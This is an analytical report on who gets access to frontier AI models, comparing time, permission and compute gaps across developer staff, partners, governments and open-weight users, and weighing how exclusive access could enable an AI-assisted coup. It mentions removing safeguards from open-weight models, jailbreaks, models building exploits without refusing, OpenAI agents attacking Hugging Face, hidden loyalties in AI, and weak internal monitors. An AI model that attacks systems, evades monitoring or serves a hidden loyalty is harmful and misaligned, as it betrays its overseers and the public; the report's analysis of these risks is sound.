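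Read literally, OpenAI's rules forbid a trade association from using ChatGPT to plan its lobbying. This seems hard to enforce consistently, since a lobbyist's request for a bill summary looks the same as anyone else's. A company can suspend accounts it catches, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish how often it does so for political misuse. It is unclear whether Anthropic's monitoring of Fable accounts covers political misuse, and a user could divide the work among several accounts or providers.

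The written rules are therefore much weaker than the filters on hacking. They probably deter large firms, which have lawyers and reputations to protect, more than they deter an individual with a credit card.

### Countries without service

Anthropic and OpenAI publish lists of the countries they serve. In 2025, neither list included mainland China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. That September, Anthropic also barred companies that are more than half owned by firms from unsupported countries, wherever they operate, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore can't buy Claude.

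A rule based on location is easier to apply to a company that signs a contract than to individuals, who can disguise where they are or buy access through someone else. Anthropic says that illicit distillation of Claude takes place on an industrial scale, so many unwanted customers are evidently getting through. The company reported that the protections it now uses in Fable 5.2 had cut the data these users collected by 90% to 99%.

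People in unsupported countries also have other suppliers. Alibaba released Qwen4-Max on 16 November at $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, a small fraction of the price of Fable or Astra. Alibaba has not released the model's weights, so, like the American flagships, it is available only through the developer's servers.

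## Users of open-weight models

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, let anyone download its best model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, twelve days before Alibaba put Qwen4-Max on sale without releasing its weights. Moonshot had been selling the model through its own apps and API since 23 October 2026, when its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised the weights by 4 November. Moonshot met that deadline, and on 5 November TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the files were on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

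### What changes when the user holds the weights

Nobody can withdraw a model from someone who runs it on their own machines. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says users benefit because they can keep their data to themselves and adapt the model to their own work, and because the developer can't alter or retire it. The developer also can't ban users or see what they ask, and users can remove its safeguards, including filters and trained refusals.

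This applies only to people who run the model themselves. Many others use open-weight models through a hosting service, which can keep logs and close accounts. Amazon sells access to its own open-weight model, Ergo, on its Bedrock platform. Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* reports that Amazon promises to store neither prompts nor outputs. Bedrock customers have to trust that promise unless they download Ergo and run it themselves.

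Licenses still set legal conditions. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot lets anyone use, modify and redistribute Kimi K3.1 Pro, but a company that offers it as a service and bills more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement. Products with over 100 million monthly users, or over $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name. Amazon's license permits commercial use, subject to an acceptable use policy. Such terms matter to a business with assets and a legal department but are unlikely to stop a criminal. Llama's license did not stop researchers linked to China's military from using the model.

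### What Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo cost to run

Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December. The table compares both models with Claude Fable 5.2. The scores are for 3 December and come from the Progress Index of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, as reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Active parameters are those the model uses to process any one token.

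| | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Amazon Ergo | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Public since 4 November | Public since 1 December | Private |
| Total parameters | 2.8 trillion | 1.1 trillion | Not public |
| Active parameters | 104 billion | 55 billion | Not public |
| Hosted price per million input tokens | $2 | $1 | $8 |
| Hosted price per million output tokens | $10 | $3 | $40 |
| Progress Index v1 | 337 | 323 | 368 |

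Open-weight models are free to download but need expensive hardware to run. Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* reports that the most compressed version of Ergo needs at least four of Nvidia's GB300 processors, and the full version needs 16 GPUs. Data-center chips of this kind usually cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Kimi has about two and a half times as many parameters as Ergo, so it would need more than twice as much memory at the same level of compression. A university department or a medium-sized company could afford to run Ergo, but most individuals couldn't.

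Individuals can run smaller models at home, but these are much weaker. Artificial Analysis also publishes an Intelligence Index, which it revises more often than the Progress Index. In late November, Fable 5.2 led it with 65 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B, which people can often run locally, had 20. Fable's score comes from its most expensive setting. One setting down, it scores 62, level with its closest competitors, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The gap between Qwen and Kimi is therefore larger than the gap between Kimi and Fable, at least in index points.

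Users who pay a hosting service don't have to buy hardware, and Kimi's tokens cost a quarter as much as Fable's. Closed models can also be cheap. Google launched the closed model Gemini 4 Carbon at the same $2 and $10, although Hindustan Times reports that this price is introductory and will later double.

Token prices are also an imperfect guide to the cost of a finished job. Amazon reported that software engineering tasks cost an average of $1.41 with Ergo and $1.58 with Kimi, although Ergo's output tokens cost 70% less. Ergo probably used many more of them. AISI found larger savings when it compared older models at list prices. A run of 100 million tokens on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the weakest of the three.

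### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. The average gap was 8 points on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. To measure the lag in months, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. In October 2025, it had put the lag since January 2023 at three months.

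The test favors open models. Epoch resampled its benchmark data many times and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch instead required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grew from four months to six.

In July, AISI measured hacking ability alone. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network that AISI had used to test Claude Mythos, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag behind closed models at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for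 open models released between January and September 2025.

AISI warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities. It also doubted that the result could predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Later tests suggest that open models were slow to do so. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, beat GLM-5.2 in AISI and CAISI's joint test, but The Decoder describes the gap between Kimi K3 and the leading American models as wide. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking at six to seven months, based on Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so Epoch's estimate doesn't prove that the gap has widened since July, but it gives no sign that the gap is still narrowing.

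Raschka has the newest general estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each major open-weight release, he looked up the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on the Progress Index. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which put it 64 days behind on the day its weights came out. Ergo was 175 days behind. By 3 December, Kimi's lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had come out. A model's lag is shortest on its release day, and Epoch's daily average also includes the days between releases.

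Kimi's lag is probably longer than three months. It had matched Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index, but in late October it scored 46 on the Intelligence Index, compared with 57 for GPT-6 Astra, which came out only two days after Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis designed the Progress Index for comparisons over several years. It has recently added tests to the Intelligence Index on which Chinese models do worse, including one that measures how often a model makes things up.

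Another reason for doubt, according to Epoch, is that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder at improving scores on public ones. Figures from Amazon (2026) fit this explanation. On DeepSWE, a public coding test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3. On tasks from Amazon's own businesses, which it had kept out of its training data, Kimi scored 58.6 and Opus 85.3. Amazon chose these tasks, so the 65.4 scored by its own model, Ergo, deserves some caution, but that hardly explains why Kimi fell from ahead of Opus to far behind it. The gap is also large in science, where GPT-6 Astra scored 67.9 on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 and Kimi scored 35.7.

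For general use, open-weight models therefore seem more likely to trail the best public closed models by four to six months than by three. All of these studies leave out models that companies keep to themselves, such as the one OpenAI used for its mathematics papers, so open-weight users are further behind developers' staff than any of these figures.

### Open weights as a check on exclusive access

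It is harder for a few people to keep capabilities from those who could hold them in check when a comparable model is free to download. A newspaper, an opposition party or a small country can run Kimi without asking anyone's permission. The Commerce Department's June order took Fable offline, but it could not have done the same to the copies of Kimi K2.7 that people already had. Anthropic says that model found the same flaws.

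Open models are now good enough to be useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, which drew wide attention in January 2025. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic a lot of money.

The best example of an open model protecting its user comes from July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Security researchers who complain about the limits on OpenAI's Daybreak Blue make the related point that defenders need tools no vendor can restrict.

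But open weights have two serious weaknesses as a check on power. One is computing power. An opposition party running Kimi on a rack of GPUs could not have matched a company that could run 10,000 agents on a better model for 88 hours. The other is that people who want power can download the model too. A group planning something illegal would have good reason to choose a model that leaves no record with any company, whereas Anthropic or OpenAI might notice a suspicious pattern of requests.

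The case against open weights rests mainly on hacking, and the evidence for it is fairly strong. Safeguards did little to hinder AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, and Kimi K3 helped AISI and CAISI develop exploits and carry out offensive operations without refusing. In October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits for about $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes, but users had not yet received them. These were all tests by researchers, so they show what an attacker could do cheaply, but not how many attackers are doing it.

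Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, calls Delangue's argument overstated, saying that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. This is a good objection to releasing a model as capable at hacking as Mythos. It is less persuasive against a model that trails the frontier by six months, because defenders with access to the best closed models can use that time to repair the flaws an open model would find. This is why AISI describes the lag as preparation time. But the lag helps only defenders who have access to a better model or install the repairs, and the hospitals Papadatos worries about may lack that access and leave the repairs uninstalled.

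So the lag that makes open weights a weaker check on power also makes them less dangerous. Developers can adjust this balance further. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights while it finished safety work (Abdullahi, *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. By Moonshot's own figures, the released model solves 81% of the problems on a difficult exploit test, and an unrestricted version solves 90.5%. The reduction is modest, but the approach is promising, because people who want to scrutinize a government or a rival company mostly need help with research, law and code, which a model that is bad at hacking could still provide.

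No government seems to enforce such restraint. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models reportedly does not cover open-source ones so far.

### Dependence on a few developers

This check lasts only as long as someone keeps publishing good weights, and the best ones come from China. Without Chinese releases, the leading open-weight model on 3 December would have been Ergo, which had been out for two days and was 177 days behind the frontier. The actual leader, Kimi, was 93 days behind.

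Chinese developers may not keep releasing open-weight models this close to the frontier. Alibaba kept its larger Qwen 4 model closed after years of releasing weights. Zhipu AI, the company behind Z.ai, has reportedly delayed its next models because it has less access to advanced chips. The US had tightened the rules on Asian data centers that rent computing power to Chinese firms, and Huawei's upcoming replacement chip, the Ascend 950DT, is far slower than Nvidia's newest processor. American companies have also made distillation harder. Tom's Hardware estimates that the lag could reach nine months as a result, up from the three to six that Mozilla found in September. That estimate is shaky because Tom's Hardware treats Epoch's result on hacking as a measure of general ability.

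American companies could fill some of the gap. Meta kept its Muse Spark model closed from April until it published an open version this autumn. The Indian Express' *Meta’s open-weight gambit points to AI’s changing global play* notes that Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 beat it on a test of command-line work. Google has not released a new generation of its open Gemma models since April.

These are commercial decisions, and companies can reverse them. Moonshot sells access to Kimi, so free copies compete with its own service, which may be why its license restricts large hosting companies. Amazon's reasons look more durable, because it earns money when customers run models in its cloud, and a strong open model gives them more reason to do so. But Amazon could decide that its next model is too valuable to give away. Anyone who had downloaded Ergo would keep it but would fall further behind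 the frontier until another developer released something better.

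## How large the gaps between the tiers are

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on a known date, so it is possible to calculate how long open-weight users waited. The wait is harder to measure for tiers closer to the developer, because companies rarely announce when their own staff or first partners began using a model. The table gives the public dates for five models from 2026. The last column shows the number of days between the first partners' access and the public's.

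| Model | First known internal use | Outside testing | First partners | Government customers | General availability | Partners' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February | Before 7 April, on an earlier version | 7 April, after a small pilot | April, reportedly (NSA, NASA) | Never; Fable 5 on 9 June | 63 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Unknown | By CAISI, dates unknown | 26 June | Unknown | 9 July | 13 days |
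| GPT-6 Astra | Unknown | Before 3 September, start unknown | 3 September | Unknown | From 4 September, on paid plans | 1 day |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Before 28 October, start unknown | Unknown | Week of 28 October | Unknown | 10 November | 13 days at most |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Unknown | Before 9 November, start unknown | Before 9 November, start unknown | 30 November, on GovCloud | 9 November, as Fable 5.2 | Unknown |

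Only the row for Mythos Preview has a public date for the staff's first use. Anthropic's employees had the model 42 days before the launch partners, who had it 63 days before the public got anything comparable, so staff were 105 days ahead of the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes the public's version, Fable 5, as the company's first Mythos-class model for general use.

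The other partners whose lead is known were ahead by two weeks or less. That isn't enough to show that partners' leads are shrinking, because the reasons for the delays differed. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back because it thought no safeguards were good enough, and OpenAI delayed Sol because the White House asked it to.

Google's staff used Carbon in their own coding before the announcement, long enough to compare its rate of serious misbehavior with that of the previous model, Argon. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) reports the comparison but gives no start date. Google also takes part in a voluntary US government program that tests models before release, according to Mediasat's *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, its most powerful AI model* (2026), but the dates for Carbon are not public. Google opened its Fairwind Program to governments as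 well as companies on 2 September, according to *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026). It is unclear whether any government used Carbon before the public did.

The evidence for Mythos 5.2 is indirect. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic this autumn and described three internal systems, which it called Models 2, 3 and 4. thezvi identifies Mythos 5.2 as a variant of Model 3. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Model 3 finished training in August or September, so Anthropic had some version of it 40 to 100 days before the public did. Model 4 finished in September or October, and Anthropic's staff were already using a more capable model when customers got Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

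Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше* reports that selected partners had also been using a preview of Fable 5.2 "for some time" before its release. On release day, a startup called Physical Superintelligence announced a mathematical proof that it credited to a non-public Anthropic model. Anthropic would not confirm or deny that the model was Fable 5.2.

### What a lead is worth

One way to convert a lead in months into a gap in capability is to compare the length of tasks that models can do, meaning how long a skilled person would need for the hardest tasks a model completes at some fixed success rate. If this length doubles every D months, a model with a lead of L months can do tasks 2^(L/D) times as long.

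With D = 4, a two-month lead, roughly what Glasswing partners had over the public, corresponds to a factor of about 1.4. AISI found a lead of four to seven months over open-weight models at hacking, which corresponds to a factor of 2 to about 3.4. A 13-day preview corresponds to a factor of about 1.08, which few users would notice.

The four-month doubling time is an assumption. The best measurement behind it is AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, which would lower the three factors to 1.3, 1.8 and 2.8. AISI made that estimate before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 jumped ahead in April, so four months is reasonable for hacking, though it may be wrong for law or biology.

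The results depend heavily on D. If progress sped up until D was one month, a four-month lead would be worth a factor of 16, and the 13-day preview of GPT-5.6 Sol would have been worth as much as a 52-day preview when D is four months.

Progress does seem to be speeding up, though not by that much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It attributes most of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. METR's benchmark index doesn't measure task length, so a doubled rate doesn't necessarily halve D. But cutting the four months to one would take a fourfold acceleration, more than METR's upper figure, and the four months may already include some of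 the acceleration METR found. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next year, but it was not confident about this.

The formula also assumes that both sides improve at the same pace. If a developer's own models speed up its research, its competitors may fall further behind each month. For example, a leader's models might be able to do tasks twice as long as a competitor's. If the leader's task length doubles every two months and the competitor's every four, after a year the leader's has doubled six times and the competitor's three, and the ratio has grown from 2 to 16. The leader's ordinary customers are better protected from falling behind, because each release lets them catch up to whatever the company is willing to sell.

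METR's estimates don't establish whether Anthropic is pulling ahead like this. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a speed-up of 1.9 for Anthropic's models, but only 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic could be accelerating more than its rivals, but METR suggests that its earlier scores may instead have been too low, or that it may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do.

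These factors are illustrations, because a model that can do tasks twice as long is not twice as useful. Moving from eight-hour to sixteen-hour tasks could let a model do a job that takes a person ten hours, but someone who only needs one-hour jobs done gains almost nothing. The tests also favor work that is easy to check. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes METR's concern that such tasks could exaggerate the real improvement. Advising a politician or running a company is much harder to grade, and a lead there could be larger or smaller than the formula suggests.

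In informal polls, Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, roughly double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. That increase would fit a doubling every four months surprisingly well, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence.

### The permission gap

On the security benchmark CyScenarioBench, a higher access tier raised the score more than four times as much as ten weeks of model progress did. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, scored 61.7%, and that Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% ten weeks later, a gain of about 15 percentage points. In Anthropic's 50-attempt test of access tiers on the same benchmark, Opus 5.5 scored 0% with an ordinary account and 68% with Red Team Access.

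The permission gap can also grow while an ordinary customer's model improves. Since June, verified users have moved from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2, but when Fable blocks a security request, Opus 4.8 still answers it. The gap on these requests is therefore wider than it was in June. Anthropic could narrow it by choosing a newer fallback model, as it already has for biology.

Customers can get around the gap by passing verification, finding a jailbreak, or using an open-weight model without safeguards. Open-weight models limit how large the gap can become. Epoch estimated that they trail the best closed models in hacking by six to seven months, so a determined person outside the security programs is very roughly that far behind, if they can afford to run an open model. Developers could raise this limit by removing hacking skills from open models, as Moonshot partly did with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

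### The compute gap

OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel for flaws reportedly cost $1.2 million. At $40 per million output tokens, the price of both Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, that sum buys at most 30 billion output tokens, or about 22 billion words, because customers also pay for input. A person who spends $20 at the same price gets 500,000 output tokens. OpenAI presumably doesn't charge itself the list price, so the same money probably buys more tokens inside the company.

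Falling prices help everyone but don't close this gap. In April, when Mythos Preview cost $125 per million output tokens, $1.2 million would have bought 9.6 billion tokens. The same sum now buys about three times as many tokens of a better model, but this is true of every budget, so the ratio between a large budget and a small one stays the same.

Extra tokens are most useful when a user can try many times and easily recognize a success. On FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 mathematics problems, GPT-6 Astra reportedly solved two within a fixed budget and five across attempts that cost more than $220,000, or over $44,000 per solved problem. Spending more on the same model was only a partial substitute for a better one, since 63 problems remained unsolved.

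Running many agents at once suits finding software flaws and proving theorems because a computer can check the answers. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that about 1,000 Fable 5.2 agents took 30 hours to rewrite the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form a computer can verify. An earlier research version of Claude had needed 11 days. In another project, more than 1,000 agents worked for eight days to build a prototype operating system that runs on a laptop, which is at least 192,000 agent-hours if all of them worked throughout. Any business could attempt the same with the public model if it could pay for it. It would probably gain much less by running a thousand agents on a question of political strategy, because someone would have to judge which answer was best.

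The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the overall gap between AI companies and ordinary users at "like 10,000x more compute". He gives no source. The figure would fit OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project, which used 10,000 agents, if an ordinary user runs one agent at a time. But that project was exceptional, and the average employee surely uses much less compute.

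### The largest gap for each tier

Each of the other groups is behind developer staff in a different way.

- Invited partners lost most through time and restrictions on use. Glasswing members got Mythos Preview six weeks after Anthropic's staff and could use it only for security.
- Verified security professionals now wait very little for general models, so permission matters most to them. A member of Daybreak Blue still can't get help with most exploit work, while Red members mainly lack computing power and sometimes wait weeks for the newest specialized model.
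- Government testers have few restrictions on what they may ask, but they may have little time. They may also get an earlier version than the one the company releases.
- Defense and other public-sector customers who rely on GovCloud had the longest known wait among the closed-model tiers. A Mythos model arrived there 237 days after the first Glasswing partners got one. Nobody outside knows whether agencies on classified networks waited as long.
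- Businesses and the general public are mostly affected by permission if they work in security or biology, and by computing power if they work on anything else.
- Open-weight users have no permission gap unless the developer has removed skills from the model itself. Their largest gap is time, probably four to six months for general use, and a shortage of hardware makes it worse.

For most people, the delay before a public release is the least important of the three gaps. If OpenAI had given everyone Astra on the same day as the selected organizations, ordinary customers would have gained about one day. A larger allowance would have helped them much more. This holds only for released models, because customers can't buy permission or tokens for a model that isn't on sale. When a company keeps its best model to itself, time remains the largest gap between its staff and everyone else.

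### What outsiders cannot measure

We know least about the gap between staff and the public, because the companies control most of the evidence. The safety report for Anthropic's small model Haiku 5.5 put the speed-up in progress at 1.7, but according to Infobae, METR's estimate rose to 1.9 once it included models Anthropic had not released. Estimates based only on public models will understate how fast the frontier is moving, and therefore how far ahead the staff are.

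METR got unusually deep access, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and about 15 interviews with staff. In exchange, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, replied that publishing it would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

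That is a good reason to hide the causes of the speed-up, but it doesn't justify hiding when staff started using a model, since that date would tell a competitor almost nothing about how to build one. Publishing the date for each release would complete the first column of the table.

Delays in disclosure can matter as much as missing numbers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR, which had seen a private version of the risk report, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The public read this in November. According to thezvi, the day after Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, it announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold.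 The company based that decision on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's best published scores, because they depended on internal test systems, large computing budgets or settings that the public API lacks. It found similar practices across the industry and said Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI or Google in some respects. Someone who compares a published score with their own results can't easily tell whether the difference comes from a better model, looser safeguards or more computing power.

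## Which tiers could help a small group gain power

Early access to a frontier model, or permission to use it more freely, might help someone illegally take or keep control of a government. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes a detailed case for this worry. Forethought, a research institute that studies very fast AI progress, published the report in April 2025, a year before Anthropic held Claude Mythos back from the public.

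### The argument from exclusive access

A coup normally needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to apply the new rules, and enough of the country to keep working. Any of these people can refuse. Davidson and his co-authors argue that advanced AI could remove much of this check by doing their jobs. They estimate that by 2030 a company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of such a system, if each copy needed no more computing power than a human brain.

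Some of the dangers they describe concern loyalty. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys nobody else, or a developer could build systems with a hidden loyalty to its chief executive. These plans work only once AI runs large parts of an army or a government. Exclusive access, where a few people have capabilities that those who could check them lack, is dangerous even before then, and it depends directly on who gets which model.

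If everybody had equally good AI, taking over a country would probably still be hard, because different groups could keep each other in check. But access will probably narrow, both between companies and inside them.

Several things could reduce the number of companies at the frontier. Training costs are rising, and one estimate puts the cost of the largest training run above $1 billion by the start of 2027. A company whose models automated AI research might improve them so fast that no competitor could catch up. A government might also merge the leading projects in the name of security. Whoever led would probably keep its best hacking and military research abilities off the market and release everything else late.

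Access could also narrow inside the leading company. As models grew more dangerous, the company would restrict them even among its own staff, but a chief executive could demand unmonitored use, perhaps arguing that it saves time or reduces legal risk. A president could demand the same by citing national security. A company's researchers now need its best models for their work. If AI took over the research, most researchers could leave, and the few who remained might be the only people who knew how good the models were.

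According to the paper, a small group with such an advantage could have AI design weapons and robots build them, with no human workers to raise the alarm. If the army already relied on autonomous weapons, the group could hack them, switching some off and taking control of others. It could also use AI for politics, such as planning election campaigns, finding gaps in a constitution and choosing which opponents to prosecute.

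A plotter might not need to win over most of the army. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 interview on the podcast AXRP, Davidson draws on a book by Naunihal Singh, who argues that soldiers mostly want to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore seize radio stations and announce that they have already won, and if nobody contradicts them, the claim can become true. AI that could break into military communications would be very useful for convincing soldiers that the plotters have won.

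The paper's argument explicitly concerns AI much more capable than any that existed in 2025, able to beat the best human experts at the relevant tasks. In 2026, models did find software flaws and mathematical proofs that experts had missed for years, but no army appears to have replaced its soldiers with robots. The political route needs the least new technology because it works through existing elections, courts and ministries.

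### What has happened since

The paper predicted that companies would withhold their strongest hacking models from the public, and within a year Anthropic did so with Mythos Preview. It also predicted that some employees would lose access, but Anthropic's staff used Mythos widely. The frontier has not narrowed to one company either. The lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, about once every seven weeks.

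This is a good reason to doubt that one company will soon be able to overpower everyone else. It does less to answer the worry about exclusive access, because the people who would have to stop a coup are mostly judges, legislators, soldiers and journalists. If Anthropic and OpenAI both have models that can break into well-protected systems, and both restrict them, neither is alone at the frontier, but a parliamentary committee still has no comparable model.

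Davidson has estimated a roughly 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup over the next 30 years, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. No data could confirm this estimate, but it suggests he considers a coup unlikely and still well worth preventing.

Hadshar also argues, in an interview that Zershaaneh Qureshi wrote up, that power could concentrate more slowly, without a coup or any dramatic end to democracy. Courts and legislatures developed over centuries to work at human speed, and she doubts that they would automatically keep up with an enormous AI workforce. But in *Extreme power concentration*, she notes that power is still substantially distributed today, although the three richest men together own more than $1 trillion.

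Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon a warning shot. They treat a case as extreme only if AI helps a few people acquire power, those people use it to disempower most others, and nobody can then reverse the result. Better access to models contributes mainly to the first condition. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) similarly cautions that concentration alone doesn't establish a catastrophe. Anyone who predicts one has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the usual ways of correcting abuses would fail. That demand is fair, and currently hard to meet for most tiers.

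### Five questions about each tier

The argument suggests five questions to ask about any tier. Do its users have something that others lack? Would it help them seize or keep power? Can they run it on a large scale? Does anyone independent of them record how they use it? How long does their advantage last?

The table gives short answers for early December 2026. The developer counts as independent of its customers because it is a separate organization that can normally end their access.

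| Tier | Exclusive? | Useful for gaining power? | Large scale? | Independent record of use? | Length of lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer staff | Yes, for unreleased models | Yes: hacking, strategy, AI research | Yes, more than almost any customer | None known | Roughly 40 to 105 days over the public at Anthropic |
| Invited partners | Partly, since about 200 organizations had Mythos by June | Mostly hacking | If they can pay | Yes, by the developer | 1 to 63 days in known cases |
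| Verified professionals | Partly, since thousands have some extra permissions | Hacking | If they can pay | Yes, by the developer | No fixed end for permissions |
| Government testers | Partly | Hacking, and early knowledge of what models can do | For tests | Unclear | Probably weeks |
| Defense and intelligence | Looser rules, but usually not newer models | Yes: surveillance, planning, cyber operations | Unknown | Not by the developer, for Claude Gov | As long as the contract |
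| Businesses and the public | No | Yes: advice and persuasion | If they can pay | Usually, by the developer | None |
| Open-weight users | No | Yes, including hacking | If they have the hardware | None if they run it themselves | None, about four to six months behind |

Invited partners and verified professionals are less worrying than their permissions suggest. If a private red team used Mythos to attack an election authority, Anthropic would have records of it and could close the account. Many others with access could also find the same flaws and help fix them. The advantage that partners and professionals get from access is more likely to distort markets than to topple a government. In June, Axios suggested watching whether organizations with access start building products that others can't match.

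Defense and intelligence agencies are a harder case because the developer can't see what they do with Claude Gov, so the checks on them have to come from inside the government or from courts. Their main advantage may be their data, informants and power to arrest people rather than the model. Stead and Hobbs list the use of AI alongside a state's security apparatus as a separate source of advantage for this reason. An agency could repress people with a fairly ordinary model, whatever the contract's terms on surveillance.

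### Company executives

Executives of a leading developer come closest to having exclusive access. They can use models that nobody outside the company has, they influence how much computing power each project gets, and they may be able to change the rules on monitoring.

At present, the main protection is that executives need their staff. People supervised the research that Claude led at Anthropic in August, and OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes equations. A secret project of that size would have needed engineers to set it up, and colleagues who wanted the same computers would probably have noticed. Any of these people could object, resign or call a reporter.

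This protection will weaken if AI does more of the work. An executive who could ask a model to plan a project, write the code and schedule the computing would need far fewer accomplices. So the number of employees who would have to know about a large project may be a better warning sign than any benchmark score.

Existing monitors offer little help. OpenAI's monitor for its long-horizon model alerts the employee using it, which makes sense if the worry is that the model will overstep its instructions. If the worry is about the employee, someone else has to receive the alert. Disclosure laws on internal use also offer little help, because they focus on deaths and financial damage, and a model that quietly helped an executive influence an election might cause neither.

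Competitors provide some protection, because a released model from another company is usually close behind. Defenders could use it to find the same flaws or predict a plotter's next move. But outsiders can't compare a public model with one they don't know exists.

### Heads of government

Davidson told AXRP that established democracies have resisted military coups well but look more vulnerable to executive coups. In an executive coup, an elected leader removes the limits on the office step by step, for example by filling the courts with loyalists. His main example is Venezuela, which had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades. Such a takeover can take years of maneuvering, and a leader who had powerful AI and could keep it from opponents would have an advantage throughout.

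There is no public evidence that any head of government has this advantage today. The US military gets looser rules but usually waits longer than companies for new models. A prime minister and the leader of the opposition can use the same Claude Fable for advice on strategy.

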